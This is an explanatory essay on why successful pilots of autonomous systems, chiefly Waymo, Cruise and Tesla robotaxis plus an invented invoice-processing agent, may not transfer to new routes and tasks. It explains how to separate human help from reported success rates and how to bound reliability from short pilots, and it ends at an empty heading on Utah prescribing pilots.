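# Why working pilots of autonomous systems fail on new routes and tasks, and how to judge which will scale

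## What a successful pilot shows and what expansion demands

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that carry out a task without a person directing each step. They usually reach the public through a trial on chosen roads or tasks, and a system that does well in the trial can do much worse when the roads or tasks change. Driverless cars offer a long public record of this. In early 2009 Google began the self-driving car project that later became Waymo. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, challenged the first engineers to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. The engineers completed the first route in December 2009 and the last in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat*, which the company published more than ten years later.

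The public waited another ten years for a service with nobody at the wheel. Waymo invited Phoenix-area residents into a trial in 2017 and started a commercial service there in 2018 (Waymo, *Our mission is to be the world's most trusted driver*). On 8 October 2020, it opened fully driverless rides to the general public, mostly in Chandler, Arizona (Waymo, 2020). It still planned to bring back some cars with a trained operator aboard, partly to cover a larger area.

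The drives of 2009 and 2010 showed that a car could get through a hundred difficult miles on its own. To run a public service, a company also has to know how often the car fails on streets its engineers did not pick, when nobody in the front seat can take over.

### Demonstration, pilot and deployment

A demonstration shows that a system can do something at least once, under conditions its makers chose. The ten routes were demonstrations in this sense, because a route was complete once a car had driven it without intervention, which doesn't show how many attempts came before. *Google Tests Self-Driving Cars on Calif. Roads*, a news report from October 2010, said the cars had driven 1,000 miles with no human touching the controls and 140,000 miles "without much human intervention". A trained operator sat at the wheel throughout, and an engineer watched the software from the passenger seat,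 according to eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles*.

A pilot is repeated real use of a system in a limited setting, before wider use. It is better evidence than a demonstration because repeated use exposes failures that people can count, though supervision can still hide some of them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that driving with no human in the car reveals situations that supervisors or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since some of its rivals are working upwards from driver-assistance systems. The argument is still plausible, because a safety driver who brakes half a second early may prevent a failure that would otherwise have been recorded.

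A deployment is ordinary use by customers or the public, and California law distinguishes it from a pilot. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger services. Under the programmes described in CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company running a pilot carries passengers in test vehicles and may not charge them, while a company in a deployment programme may collect fares. Both types of programme have versions with and without a driver. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has its own definition. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* broadly defines a vehicle as in deployment when people outside the manufacturer operate it on public roads, or when the manufacturer sells it, leases it or carries people or goods in it for a fee, outside a testing programme.

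These definitions depend on who rides and who pays, not on how widely the system works. A regulator counts a paid service in one suburb as a deployment, but it is still a pilot for someone who wants to know whether the cars would work in London.

### The system and its setting

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal by taking actions, observing the results and choosing what to do next. Driving software does this several times a second. In an office, the term usually means a program that uses a language model to operate other software. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, compared such an agent to "an employee or an intern" when he spoke in October 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Suppose that a company uses one to process invoices. The agent opens each invoice, matches it to an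 order, enters it in the accounts and schedules the payment. (The company, and the figures given for it below, are invented.)

The operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds, hours or kinds of task in which a system is meant to work. A car's domain might be suburban streets in dry weather, and the invoice agent's might be English-language invoices from forty regular suppliers, all entered in one accounting program. California DMV rules require a car's maker to name the domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it. The invoice agent will attempt whatever arrives in the inbox unless somebody builds in a similar restriction.

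Engineers use the term "distribution shift" when a system is used in conditions that differ from those in which it was built or tested. This happens when a self-driving car developed in Arizona first drives in snow, or when the invoice agent has to process scanned paper invoices with unfamiliar tax lines from the suppliers of a newly acquired German subsidiary.

Some difficulties are present in the home setting from the start but occur infrequently. They belong to the long tail, the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have More Driving Experience Than Any Human* (Korosec, 2016) reports that Google's cars had by then met ducks in the road, a horse, and a woman in a wheelchair chasing a turkey. Rare events happen in offices too. For example, a supplier goes bankrupt, and a stranger writes to ask that the company pay the supplier's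 last invoice into a new account. The request may be legitimate or fraudulent, and the agent may not see another like it for years.

Transfer is how much of its pilot performance a system keeps in a setting it was not prepared for. Suppose a car finishes 99 of every 100 trips unaided in its home suburb and 90 in a new city, while the invoice agent handles 95 of every 100 invoices at home and 80 at the subsidiary. The car keeps about 91% of its success rate and the agent about 84%, so the car transfers better by that measure. But the car's failures rise tenfold, from 1 to 10 per 100 trips, while the agent's rise fourfold, from 5 to 20 per 100 invoices. Growth in failures is the more useful measure when failures have serious consequences.

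### Three kinds of expansion

A company can expand a working pilot by doing more of the same work in the same setting, by taking the system to more places, or by giving it more kinds of task. Companies tend to call all three "scaling" in press releases, so a forecaster has to distinguish them.

A pilot's record applies most directly to growth in volume, because the new trips come from the same mix of situations as the old ones. But more trips also bring more rare events. Waymo says its cars now navigate "one in a million events" every week. In March 2026 Dmitri Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, told the podcast host John Collison that about 3,000 cars were covering over 4 million driverless miles a week. At that rate, an event that occurs once in a million miles comes up about four times a week. A pilot that covers 10,000 miles a week would encounter it about once in two years, and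 could easily end before it happened.

More places means a different mix. A system's overall failure rate can be written as

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each w is the share of trips that fall into one kind of situation and each f is the failure rate in that situation. Take a car that fails on 1 dry trip in 10,000 and on 1 trip in 100 in heavy rain. In a pilot city where 1% of trips are in heavy rain, it fails about once in 5,000 trips. In a city where the share is 20%, it fails about once in 480. Nothing about the car has changed, and its failure rate is ten times higher.

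That calculation was possible only because the pilot included some rain. If it had none, the record would contain no information about how the car drives in rain, and another million dry trips would only make the figure for dry streets more exact. This is the main reason why a large number of successful trips is such weak evidence about new places. Dolgov made a similar point when he told Korosec that "there are miles and there are miles." He was comparing Google's 2 million miles, most of them on city streets, with the 130 million that Tesla cars had logged on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system for highways.

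Waymo plans primarily around features of the operating domain, such as freeways, snow, fog and density, rather than around cities. Dolgov told Collison that the company builds and tests for those features, then checks whether a given city falls inside the domain. The differences that are hardest to handle are not always the ones a visitor would notice. Dolgov said Waymo could not put its San Francisco driving system straight onto the streets of London, but that driving on the other side of the road is "actually not that hard for computers". Cold winters are harder because the sensors need heating and cleaning, and the car has to control its motion on slippery surfaces. Dolgov also said that the core technology generalises very well. That may be true, but a claim about transfer needs evidence from outside the pilot.

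In an earlier interview, Michigan Engineering's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses prescience and patience* (2025), Dolgov said the difficulty of driving anywhere, in any conditions, lies less in the technology than in building confidence that it can cope. California sets minimum requirements for building that confidence. Makers of light vehicles must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A maker that already has a permit and wants to amend its operating parameters must submit an updated safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and must have driven at least 25,000 test miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", the DMV's term for the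 operating domain.

A new kind of task can change what counts as a failure as well as the mix of situations. If the company asks its invoice agent to dispute wrong invoices as well as enter correct ones, the agent needs tact and some sense of when to give way, neither of which the pilot tested. Driving becomes a new kind of task when a system that steered while a person watched has to steer with nobody watching, even if the road and the car stay the same. Dolgov told Collison that this move from driver assistance to driverless operation is "a qualitative jump".

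Other tasks may be more alike than they look. Scale AI, which supplies training data, reports that Dolgov thinks long-haul trucking and ride-hailing require very similar basic capabilities, even though trucks spend more time on highways. Waymo wound down its truck programme in 2023, before any driverless freight service had tested that view.

### Karpathy's ride and the "march of nines"

Around 2014 a friend who worked on Google's project took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. Karpathy told Patel that the drive was perfect, and that he concluded the technology was very close to ready. The driverless public service in Arizona was still about six years away. One good ride is weak evidence of reliability. After a single faultless ride, a passenger cannot tell a car that fails on one ride in ten from a car that fails on one in 100,000.

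Karpathy attributes the delay to what he calls a "march of nines". Engineers often count reliability in nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one nine, while 99% reliability is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," Karpathy said, and he estimated the progress during his five years at Tesla at two or three nines.

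Passengers can't see the later nines of reliability, but they matter a great deal to an operator. Dolgov told Collison that Waymo was providing about 500,000 rides a week in March 2026. A service of that size would have 50,000 failed rides a week with one nine (90% reliability), but only five with five nines (99.999%).

The march of nines is an experienced engineer's rule of thumb, not a measured law. Karpathy was unsure whether Tesla had gained two nines or three, and did not say whether the nines referred to rides, miles or single manoeuvres. Dolgov's recollection from 2016 is similar. He told Korosec that Google solved the first 90% of the problem within two years and then spent most of its time on the last 10%, though a share of a problem is less precise than a success rate. Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-made summary of a talk, gives a much steeper version, in which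 each further nine takes ten times the effort of the one before. The summary gets the length of the ten routes wrong, so its wording may not be Dolgov's. For a product that needs three nines, a 90% demonstration represents a third of the work if each nine takes equal effort, as in Karpathy's rule, but less than 1% (1 part in 111) on the steeper one. Two forecasters who applied different rules to the same demonstration could reach estimates decades apart.

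Karpathy limits the rule to work in which failure is costly. He counts serious software among it, a comparison that needs its own examination.

The first nine of reliability has become easy to reach. Dolgov told Collison that a developer can now take an off-the-shelf model trained on images and text, fine-tune it to produce a path for a car, and it will drive "pretty darn well" in ordinary conditions. The result is still orders of magnitude short of what a driverless service needs. A good demonstration therefore sets a team apart less than it did in 2010, when few teams could produce one.

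### The forecaster's question

Anyone who has to fund, license or rely on the expansion of a pilot needs to know how well the system will perform in a particular new setting, by what date, and how much time, data and labour it will take to bring it up to standard there.

The forecaster starts with a record of what the system did and who helped it, since a success rate means little until the human help has been separated out. The forecaster then calculates how reliable the pilot was and how uncertain that figure is, and lists what will differ in the new setting. Earlier expansions of driverless services, and tests of AI agents on unfamiliar tasks, show roughly how much such differences have reduced other systems' performance. The forecaster can then choose indicators to watch, above all results from a held-out setting, which is a place or set of tasks that the developers kept out of development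 and used only for testing. The forecast comes last, as a probability with a date attached. A forecaster who starts from a rising curve of weekly rides is likely to mistake growth in volume for evidence about how the system will perform in new places and on new tasks.

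## Recording what was demonstrated and who helped

A company that announces a pilot usually reports how many trips or tasks its system has completed. That number means little without context, most of which fits on a six-line record sheet.

1. *Who chose the routes or tasks, and when?* A team that picks its own route can pick one that suits its system, even without meaning to. A route that an outsider picks after the team has stopped changing the software is much better evidence.
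2. *How many attempts did the team make, and how many did it report?* A faultless run could be the only run or the best of forty.
3. *Which conditions did the team leave out?* Permit applications are a good place to look. In December 2022 Cruise (2022), the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, asked California's regulator for permission to carry passengers at up to 35 mph and at any hour. Its record until then came from slower driving in restricted hours.
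4. *What did the team prepare for this particular setting?* For a car this means maps and local traffic rules. For the invoice agent it means the instructions, the link to the accounting program and whatever the engineers wrote about the forty suppliers. Somebody will have to prepare all of it again in the next setting, so this line is the start of an estimate of adaptation cost (the time, data and labour needed to bring a system up to standard in one more setting).
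5. *What counted as success?* A car can reach its destination after blocking a junction for ten minutes, and an agent can enter an invoice correctly and then pay it twice.
6. *Who could step in, and how often did they?* This line is usually the hardest to fill in.

If the public record has no answer, the entry should be "unknown". Companies have commercial reasons to keep some figures private, but they seldom withhold flattering ones, so a sheet with many unknowns should make a forecaster more cautious.

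### Three driving demonstrations

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan steered mostly by a program called RALPH. The program found the road ahead in video images and worked out which way to steer. The researchers handled the throttle and brake, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *No Hands Across America!*. RALPH steered for 2,800 of the 2,850 miles (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, 2015).

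That is 98% of the distance, a fair figure for steering. But the van drove none of the distance unaided, because people controlled its speed all the way. The researchers seem to have understood the difference. Pomerleau recalled that they had expected fully autonomous driving to take another 10 to 20 years, which was only about five years too optimistic if the public service in Arizona counts.

The Urban Challenge of November 2007 was a race for driverless cars. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held it on a closed air force base in Victorville, California, with human drivers providing traffic. DARPA set the checkpoints each car had to reach. It gave the teams a digital map of the road network shortly before the race and the checkpoints five minutes before the start. Thirty-five teams took part in the qualifying round, eleven reached the final and six finished. These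 counts give a completion rate of 55% for the finalists and 17% for all the teams that tried to qualify.

Even this well-documented event included some help that the results do not show. On the morning of the final, interference from a large video screen blocked the satellite positioning of Boss, Carnegie Mellon's car, which could not start until the organisers had dealt with the screen. Boss went on to win, but on a public street it would not have had this help.

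Tesla's video of October 2016 showed a Model X driving through streets and onto a highway while a man sat idle at the wheel. Its opening caption read, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." This Is Tucson reported that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, shared the video as proof that the car drove itself with "no human input at all". Almost six years later, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how the company had made the video in a lawsuit over a fatal crash.

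Elluswamy testified that Tesla's 2016 video showed the car stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one, which the system could not then do, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). The car followed a predetermined route, and drivers took control during test runs, Boing Boing (2023) reported. One car hit a fence while trying to park itself, according to a forum summary of the testimony, *Tesla promoting self-driving video was staged*. Elluswamy said the purpose was to portray "what was possible to build into the system", as quoted from the transcript in Xural's *Tesla’s 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company’s engineer testifies*. That is a defensible aim for a demonstration, but the caption also made a claim about who was driving, which viewers could not check until the facts came out in a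 court case.

| | Carnegie Mellon, 1995 | Urban Challenge, 2007 | Tesla video, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the route | The researchers | DARPA | Tesla |
| Attempts | One crossing, reported by distance | 11 finalists, 6 finishers | One film; number of test runs unknown |
| Left out | Most city driving | Pedestrians, traffic lights, speeds above 30 mph | Every road off the route |
| Prepared locally | Very little; the program found the road by video | A digital road map | A three-dimensional map of the route |
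| Success | Miles steered by the computer | All missions finished within six hours, under traffic rules | A complete drive on film |
| Who could step in | Two researchers, who controlled speed throughout and steered for about 50 miles | Officials, who could halt a car by radio | A driver at the wheel; number of takeovers unknown |

The Urban Challenge had the least realistic streets of the three, but it is the most useful to a forecaster because an outside body set the task late and reported the failures along with the successes. Its gaps are also easy to see. A forecaster in 2007 could have seen from the third row of the sheet that the race provided no information about pedestrians.

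### Kinds of human help

Later services need more detail on the last line of the sheet, because several people may be able to help one car. A safety driver sits at the controls and takes over when the car makes a mistake. An in-car monitor rides along, often in the passenger seat, and can stop the car or call for support. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a question or suggests a path for a car with no driver in it, but the car still does the driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates. When none of this works, the company sends someone to fetch the car.

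Safety drivers and remote assistants affect the record differently. When a safety driver is aboard, a mistake tends to be recorded as an intervention rather than a collision. A remote assistant takes seconds to reply, which is usually too late to prevent a crash, but can help a car that has stopped because of uncertainty about how to proceed. Remote assistance therefore raises the share of trips completed more than it improves the crash record, and a company can have an excellent safety record while its cars still depend on people to finish their trips.

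Advice from remote assistants can also make things worse. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in March 2026, cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The car could have rejected the advice, as companies say their cars will do when a suggestion is unsafe, but it followed it.

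The line between assistance and driving is not always clear either. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that its remote staff cannot drive its trucks. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says the same about its cars but describes one exception, a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo had used the tool only in training. Tesla lets remote staff take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

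### What Cruise, Waymo and Tesla have published

Under pressure, Cruise gave the most direct figures. In November 2023, shortly after Cruise stopped its driverless service, *The New York Times* reported that the company's workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, replied that people assisted the cars remotely "2-4% of the time on average". Cruise then told CNBC that a remote assistance session typically occurred every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo.

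"Four per cent of the time" and "every four miles" can both describe how often people assist the same service, though the first sounds much rarer. At an average of 12 mph, a plausible speed for a busy city, a car takes about 22 minutes to cover 4.5 miles. If it gets one session of 27 to 54 seconds in that time, people are assisting it for 2% to 4% of the time.

Vogt's main objection, as Teslarati reported, was that the newspaper's figure measured how often cars opened a session rather than how often a person helped. He also said the rate was already so low that reducing it further would save little money. The rate may therefore be a poor measure of ability, because a company may let its cars keep asking for help they could manage without if that help is cheap.

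Staffing figures varied even more. Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. *The New York Times* put Cruise's operations staff at 1.5 workers per vehicle, more than twenty times as many. The figures are compatible because most of the people who keep a fleet running are not remote assistants, but a reader who saw only the first would form a very different idea of the business from one who saw only the second.

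Waymo has published the size of its remote team but not how often the team helps. The company said it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for about every 43 of its 3,000 cars. In its letter to Markey, it also said that requests per mile have fallen and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

The staffing figure gives only a loose limit on the amount of help. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 of the fleet's 4 million weekly miles. If sessions lasted 30 seconds and agents were never idle, they could handle one every 2.8 miles, which is more often than Cruise's cars opened one. If agents were busy only 5% of the time, they would handle one every 57 miles, which is also consistent with the published numbers.

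Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had examined its remote assistance programme over several months and visited a site for several days. The auditors confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed an industry guide to remote assistance. This is useful evidence that Waymo trains its agents properly and does what it says it does. The independent audit does not settle the matter either, however, because Waymo's announcement gives no rate of requests for assistance.

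A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 forced Waymo to disclose better numbers. Its cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. At about 5 pm these requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car eventually drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest, about 60 at most.

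The commission defines such a stop as one where the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objected that its total probably included ordinary traffic delays, and that nobody can be certain whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. That is reasonable, but the same uncertainty applies to the 96%, because a car that drove on "fully autonomously" may have done so only after a person told it that the junction was clear.

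The evening also showed that one event can make hundreds of cars request help at once from the same pool of remote agents. A small pilot could easily miss this, because with twenty cars on the road there would hardly have been a queue.

Tesla's record is harder to interpret because human supervision changed during the pilot. The pilot began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human monitor in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025). Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. By the end of September, the robotaxis had been in 43 reported crashes, 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without, according to a count of federal data in the newsletter Motorhead's *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026).

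A remote operator was driving in five of those crashes. In July 2025, a car would not move forward and the monitor aboard asked for support. The operator took control, turned left, and drove over a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek (2026). A monitor was also aboard in January 2026 when another remote operator hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. The public learned about both crashes only in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions.

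Tesla marked its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five reports, and in two of them it did not list a remote operator in the relevant field. Anyone who relied on the form's tick-boxes would have blamed the software for crashes that a person caused. It would also be wrong to leave these crashes out of the system's record. According to Motorhead, in four of the five descriptions the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over, so the software had already failed to complete the trip.

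Five crashes do not show how often remote operators drive. In its letter to Markey, Tesla called remote driving rare but did not answer the question about frequency. All seven companies that Markey asked declined to give a rate. One of them, May Mobility, wrote that without a standard definition, such numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading".

May Mobility stands to benefit from that conclusion, but it is right about the numbers now public, which measure different things. Cruise counted the remote assistance sessions its cars started, Waymo has published staffing levels, and what is known about Tesla's remote driving comes from crashes. The cars also request help at different thresholds. Waymo says its cars may request help even when they could confidently proceed, so a more cautious design will produce more requests on the same street. The help ranges from confirming that a seat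 is empty to steering the car.

Even a single company's figures can mislead when they are given as shares. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The cars have probably become better at passing such obstacles, but the share would also fall if other requests had increased, and Motional gave no totals. Such numbers would be comparable if companies published requests, answers and takeovers separately, per thousand miles and by type of road.

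### Help for software agents

Much of the help that AI agents receive comes before or after a run, so a log of the run does not show it.

One form of help is selection, in which a team runs the agent several times on the same task and keeps the best result. An agent that succeeds on 30% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in five attempts on 83% of tasks. This kind of figure is known as pass@k. The 83% fairly describes the product if a computer can identify the correct result, as it can with a formal mathematical proof. If a person has to read five drafts and pick the good one, the 83% describes the agent and that person working together.

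Another is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, instructions, memory and retries. Suppose an engineer notices that one supplier prints the tax above the subtotal, and writes a rule for it. The agent's success on that supplier's invoices is then partly the engineer's work, and the rule will be no use at the German subsidiary. A scaffold that only opens files and retries after errors would carry over much better, so the fourth line of the sheet should list what the scaffold contains.

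A clerk who approves each payment does the job of a safety driver. If the clerk corrects an account number before approving a payment and doesn't record the correction, the payment will count as a success for the pilot. Tasks can also be left out of the count because the agent ran out of time or because somebody later decided that the instructions were ambiguous. Sometimes that decision is correct, but people have less reason to question the instructions when a task goes well.

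AI mathematics has examples of both good and bad record-keeping within a single year. Early in 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a test of ten unpublished research problems with a one-week limit. OpenAI first said that an unreleased model had probably solved six, then reduced the number to five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Outsiders had fixed the number of problems at ten, but it was unclear how much help the model had received. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes the attempt as a "chaotic sprint" in which people prompted the model in ways that broke the rules. OpenAI later reported that a simple, automatic prompting strategy could do the work. That result is more informative for a forecaster, even if the score is no higher.

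In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it called "a selection of ten results" on problems where there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each result had cost less than $2,000 in computing at the company's listed prices. People helped by using the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The ten proofs therefore showed that the model could do such work, but gave mathematicians no way to estimate how likely it was to solve another problem.

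The October release was much more useful in this respect. Retraction Watch reported that month that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* added that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so about 9% yielded a solution or progress. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed over a hundred problems to obtain its ten results in August, though the two sets may have differed in difficulty.

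A rate of 9% on open research problems is remarkable, and it is also useful for planning. A mathematics department that gave the model a hundred similar problems could expect solutions or progress on about nine. The single prompt matters almost as much as the denominator, because it means the rate does not depend on an expert guiding the model. However, "solutions or progress" combines two outcomes of very different value, and a forecaster would want to know how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems. OpenAI also withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, so the numerator needed a small correction.

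An outside body can remove the doubt about selection by choosing the problems in advance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives this as one purpose of its collection of open problems, saying the collection can provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics.

### From a reported rate to an unaided one

The unaided success rate is the share of trips or tasks that a system completes correctly with no human help. A forecaster can estimate it from a reported rate with two corrections:

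U = (S − H) / (N + D)

S is the number of reported successes, and H is the number of those in which a person helped. N is the number of reported attempts, and D is the number of attempts within the operating domain that the report leaves out. The formula counts the omitted attempts as failures, which is harsh but safe when nobody knows how they ended.

Suppose the supplier of the invoice agent reports 1,980 correct invoices out of 2,000, a success rate of 99%. According to the approval log, the clerk corrected 50 of the 1,980 before payment. In another 30 of them, somebody noticed that the agent was stuck and restarted it with a hint. That leaves 1,900 unaided successes out of 2,000, or 95%. A company that planned to do without the clerk would therefore get a failure rate of 5%, five times the 1% implied by the supplier's figure.

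The supplier also set aside 200 invoices during the pilot. If they came from firms outside the forty regular suppliers, they were outside the operating domain, so D is zero and the rate stays at 95%. If they came from the regular suppliers and somebody removed them because the scans were poor, the rate falls to 1,900 out of 2,200, or 86%.

For cars, the hard part is deciding what to count in H. Cruise's figure was one session every four to five miles. If sessions fell at random along the road, roughly 29% to 37% of five-mile trips would have had none. Many sessions ended without any help, so the share of unaided trips must have been higher, but the published figures do not show how much higher.

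A company's own log would narrow the range. Imagine a service that completed 9,950 of 10,000 trips, or 99.5%. On 1,500 of the completed trips, the car sent a request for help. It solved the problem before anyone answered on 1,200 of these, and a remote assistant replied on the other 300. Reviewers later judged that the reply was necessary on 200 of those 300 trips.

| What counts as help | Helped trips | Unaided success rate | Failure rate |
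|---|---|---|---|
| Any request | 1,500 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Any answer from a person | 300 | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Only answers judged necessary | 200 | 97.5% | 2.5% |

The same trips give a failure rate of 2.5% or 15.5%, depending on the definition. Counting answers is usually best, because a count of requests makes a cautious car look worse, and a count of necessary answers depends on reviewers who often work for the company. Using the same definition throughout matters more than which one is used. A forecaster who counts all answers in the pilot city but only necessary answers in the next one will see an improvement even if performance has not changed.

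## Calculating how reliable the pilot was

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period, under stated conditions. A pilot's unaided success rate estimates that probability. The estimate can be poor if the pilot was short or repeated the same few trips, and a forecaster can work out roughly how poor with simple arithmetic.

### Pilots with no failures

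A system that fails on 1 trip in 100 still has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without failing, so a pilot with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for such records. If a system completes n independent trials without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n.

The rule follows from one line of algebra. A system with failure rate p gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

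(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Any system worse than this would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a record this clean. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. They advised using it when there are more than 30 cases.

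In July 2026 Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). By the rule of three, which divides three by the number of miles, we can be about 95% confident that the rate of notable incidents was no higher than one per 127,000 miles. It could have been much lower. The result also depends on what Tesla considers notable. Federal data list 24 robotaxi crashes without a monitor aboard by the end of September, when the total had passed 1 million miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

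The 3/n bound is a cautious limit, so using it as the expected rate would make every short pilot look worse than it probably was. For a middling figure, a forecaster can use the failure rate that would have given the pilot an even chance of a clean record. That rate is about 0.69/n, or one incident per 550,000 miles for Tesla.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because it becomes more pessimistic when people combine probabilities. Suppose a pilot of 1,000 trips had no collisions, wrong turns, blocked junctions, passenger injuries or failed pick-ups. The rule gives each type of failure a bound of 0.3%, and the five bounds add up to 1.5%. But the pilot had none of these failures, so the correct bound on the total is still 0.3%.

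The same method works when there are some failures, with a larger number in place of the three.

| Failures in 1,000 trips | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The first failure raises the bound by more than half, so a company that stops its pilot just before that failure, or announces its results at a convenient moment, will look considerably more reliable than one that waits another week.

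### Deaths and other very rare failures

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they were as safe as human drivers. The US death rate from crashes was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher. This figure again comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the death rate.

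Even a much safer car would probably fail that test. A car that killed people at half the human rate would cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the company would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Proving that a car is slightly safer than people takes far more driving, and some of the study's totals are hundreds of billions of miles.

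Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles, and that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Their time estimate is now out of date. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in March 2026, a fleet would reach 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it would be carrying the public during that time, and Kalra and Paddock were concerned with proof before release. Their argument about the limits of test-driving still holds for any company with a small fleet.

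Aviation has the same difficulty. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the certification target for aviation as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can fly three billion hours to test a new part, so manufacturers also have to produce evidence about how the part works and how it could fail.

Forecasters can also count something more common than deaths, such as crashes. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, estimated from the study's graph that it would take about 1 million miles to show that driverless cars crash no more often than people do, a distance a pilot can cover. But a car may have few minor crashes and still have a rare fault that kills, so the forecaster has to assume that cars with few minor crashes also have few fatal ones.

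Engineers have also objected that these calculations ignore everything known about a car before its first mile. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list, a researcher argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, and that the useful question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. The researcher still thinks strong claims are hard to prove, because confidence after a safe run depends heavily on confidence before it.

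How reliable a car seems after a clean pilot depends heavily on what the forecaster believed beforehand. Suppose a car averages either one serious incident per million miles or one per 200,000, and then drives 380,000 miles without any. The chance of this was 68% for the better car and 15% for the worse one. A forecaster who began 50% sure that the car was the better one should now be 82% sure, while one who began 10% sure should be only 34% sure. They will keep disagreeing until there is much more driving or some other evidence about the design.

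### Utah's prescribing pilots

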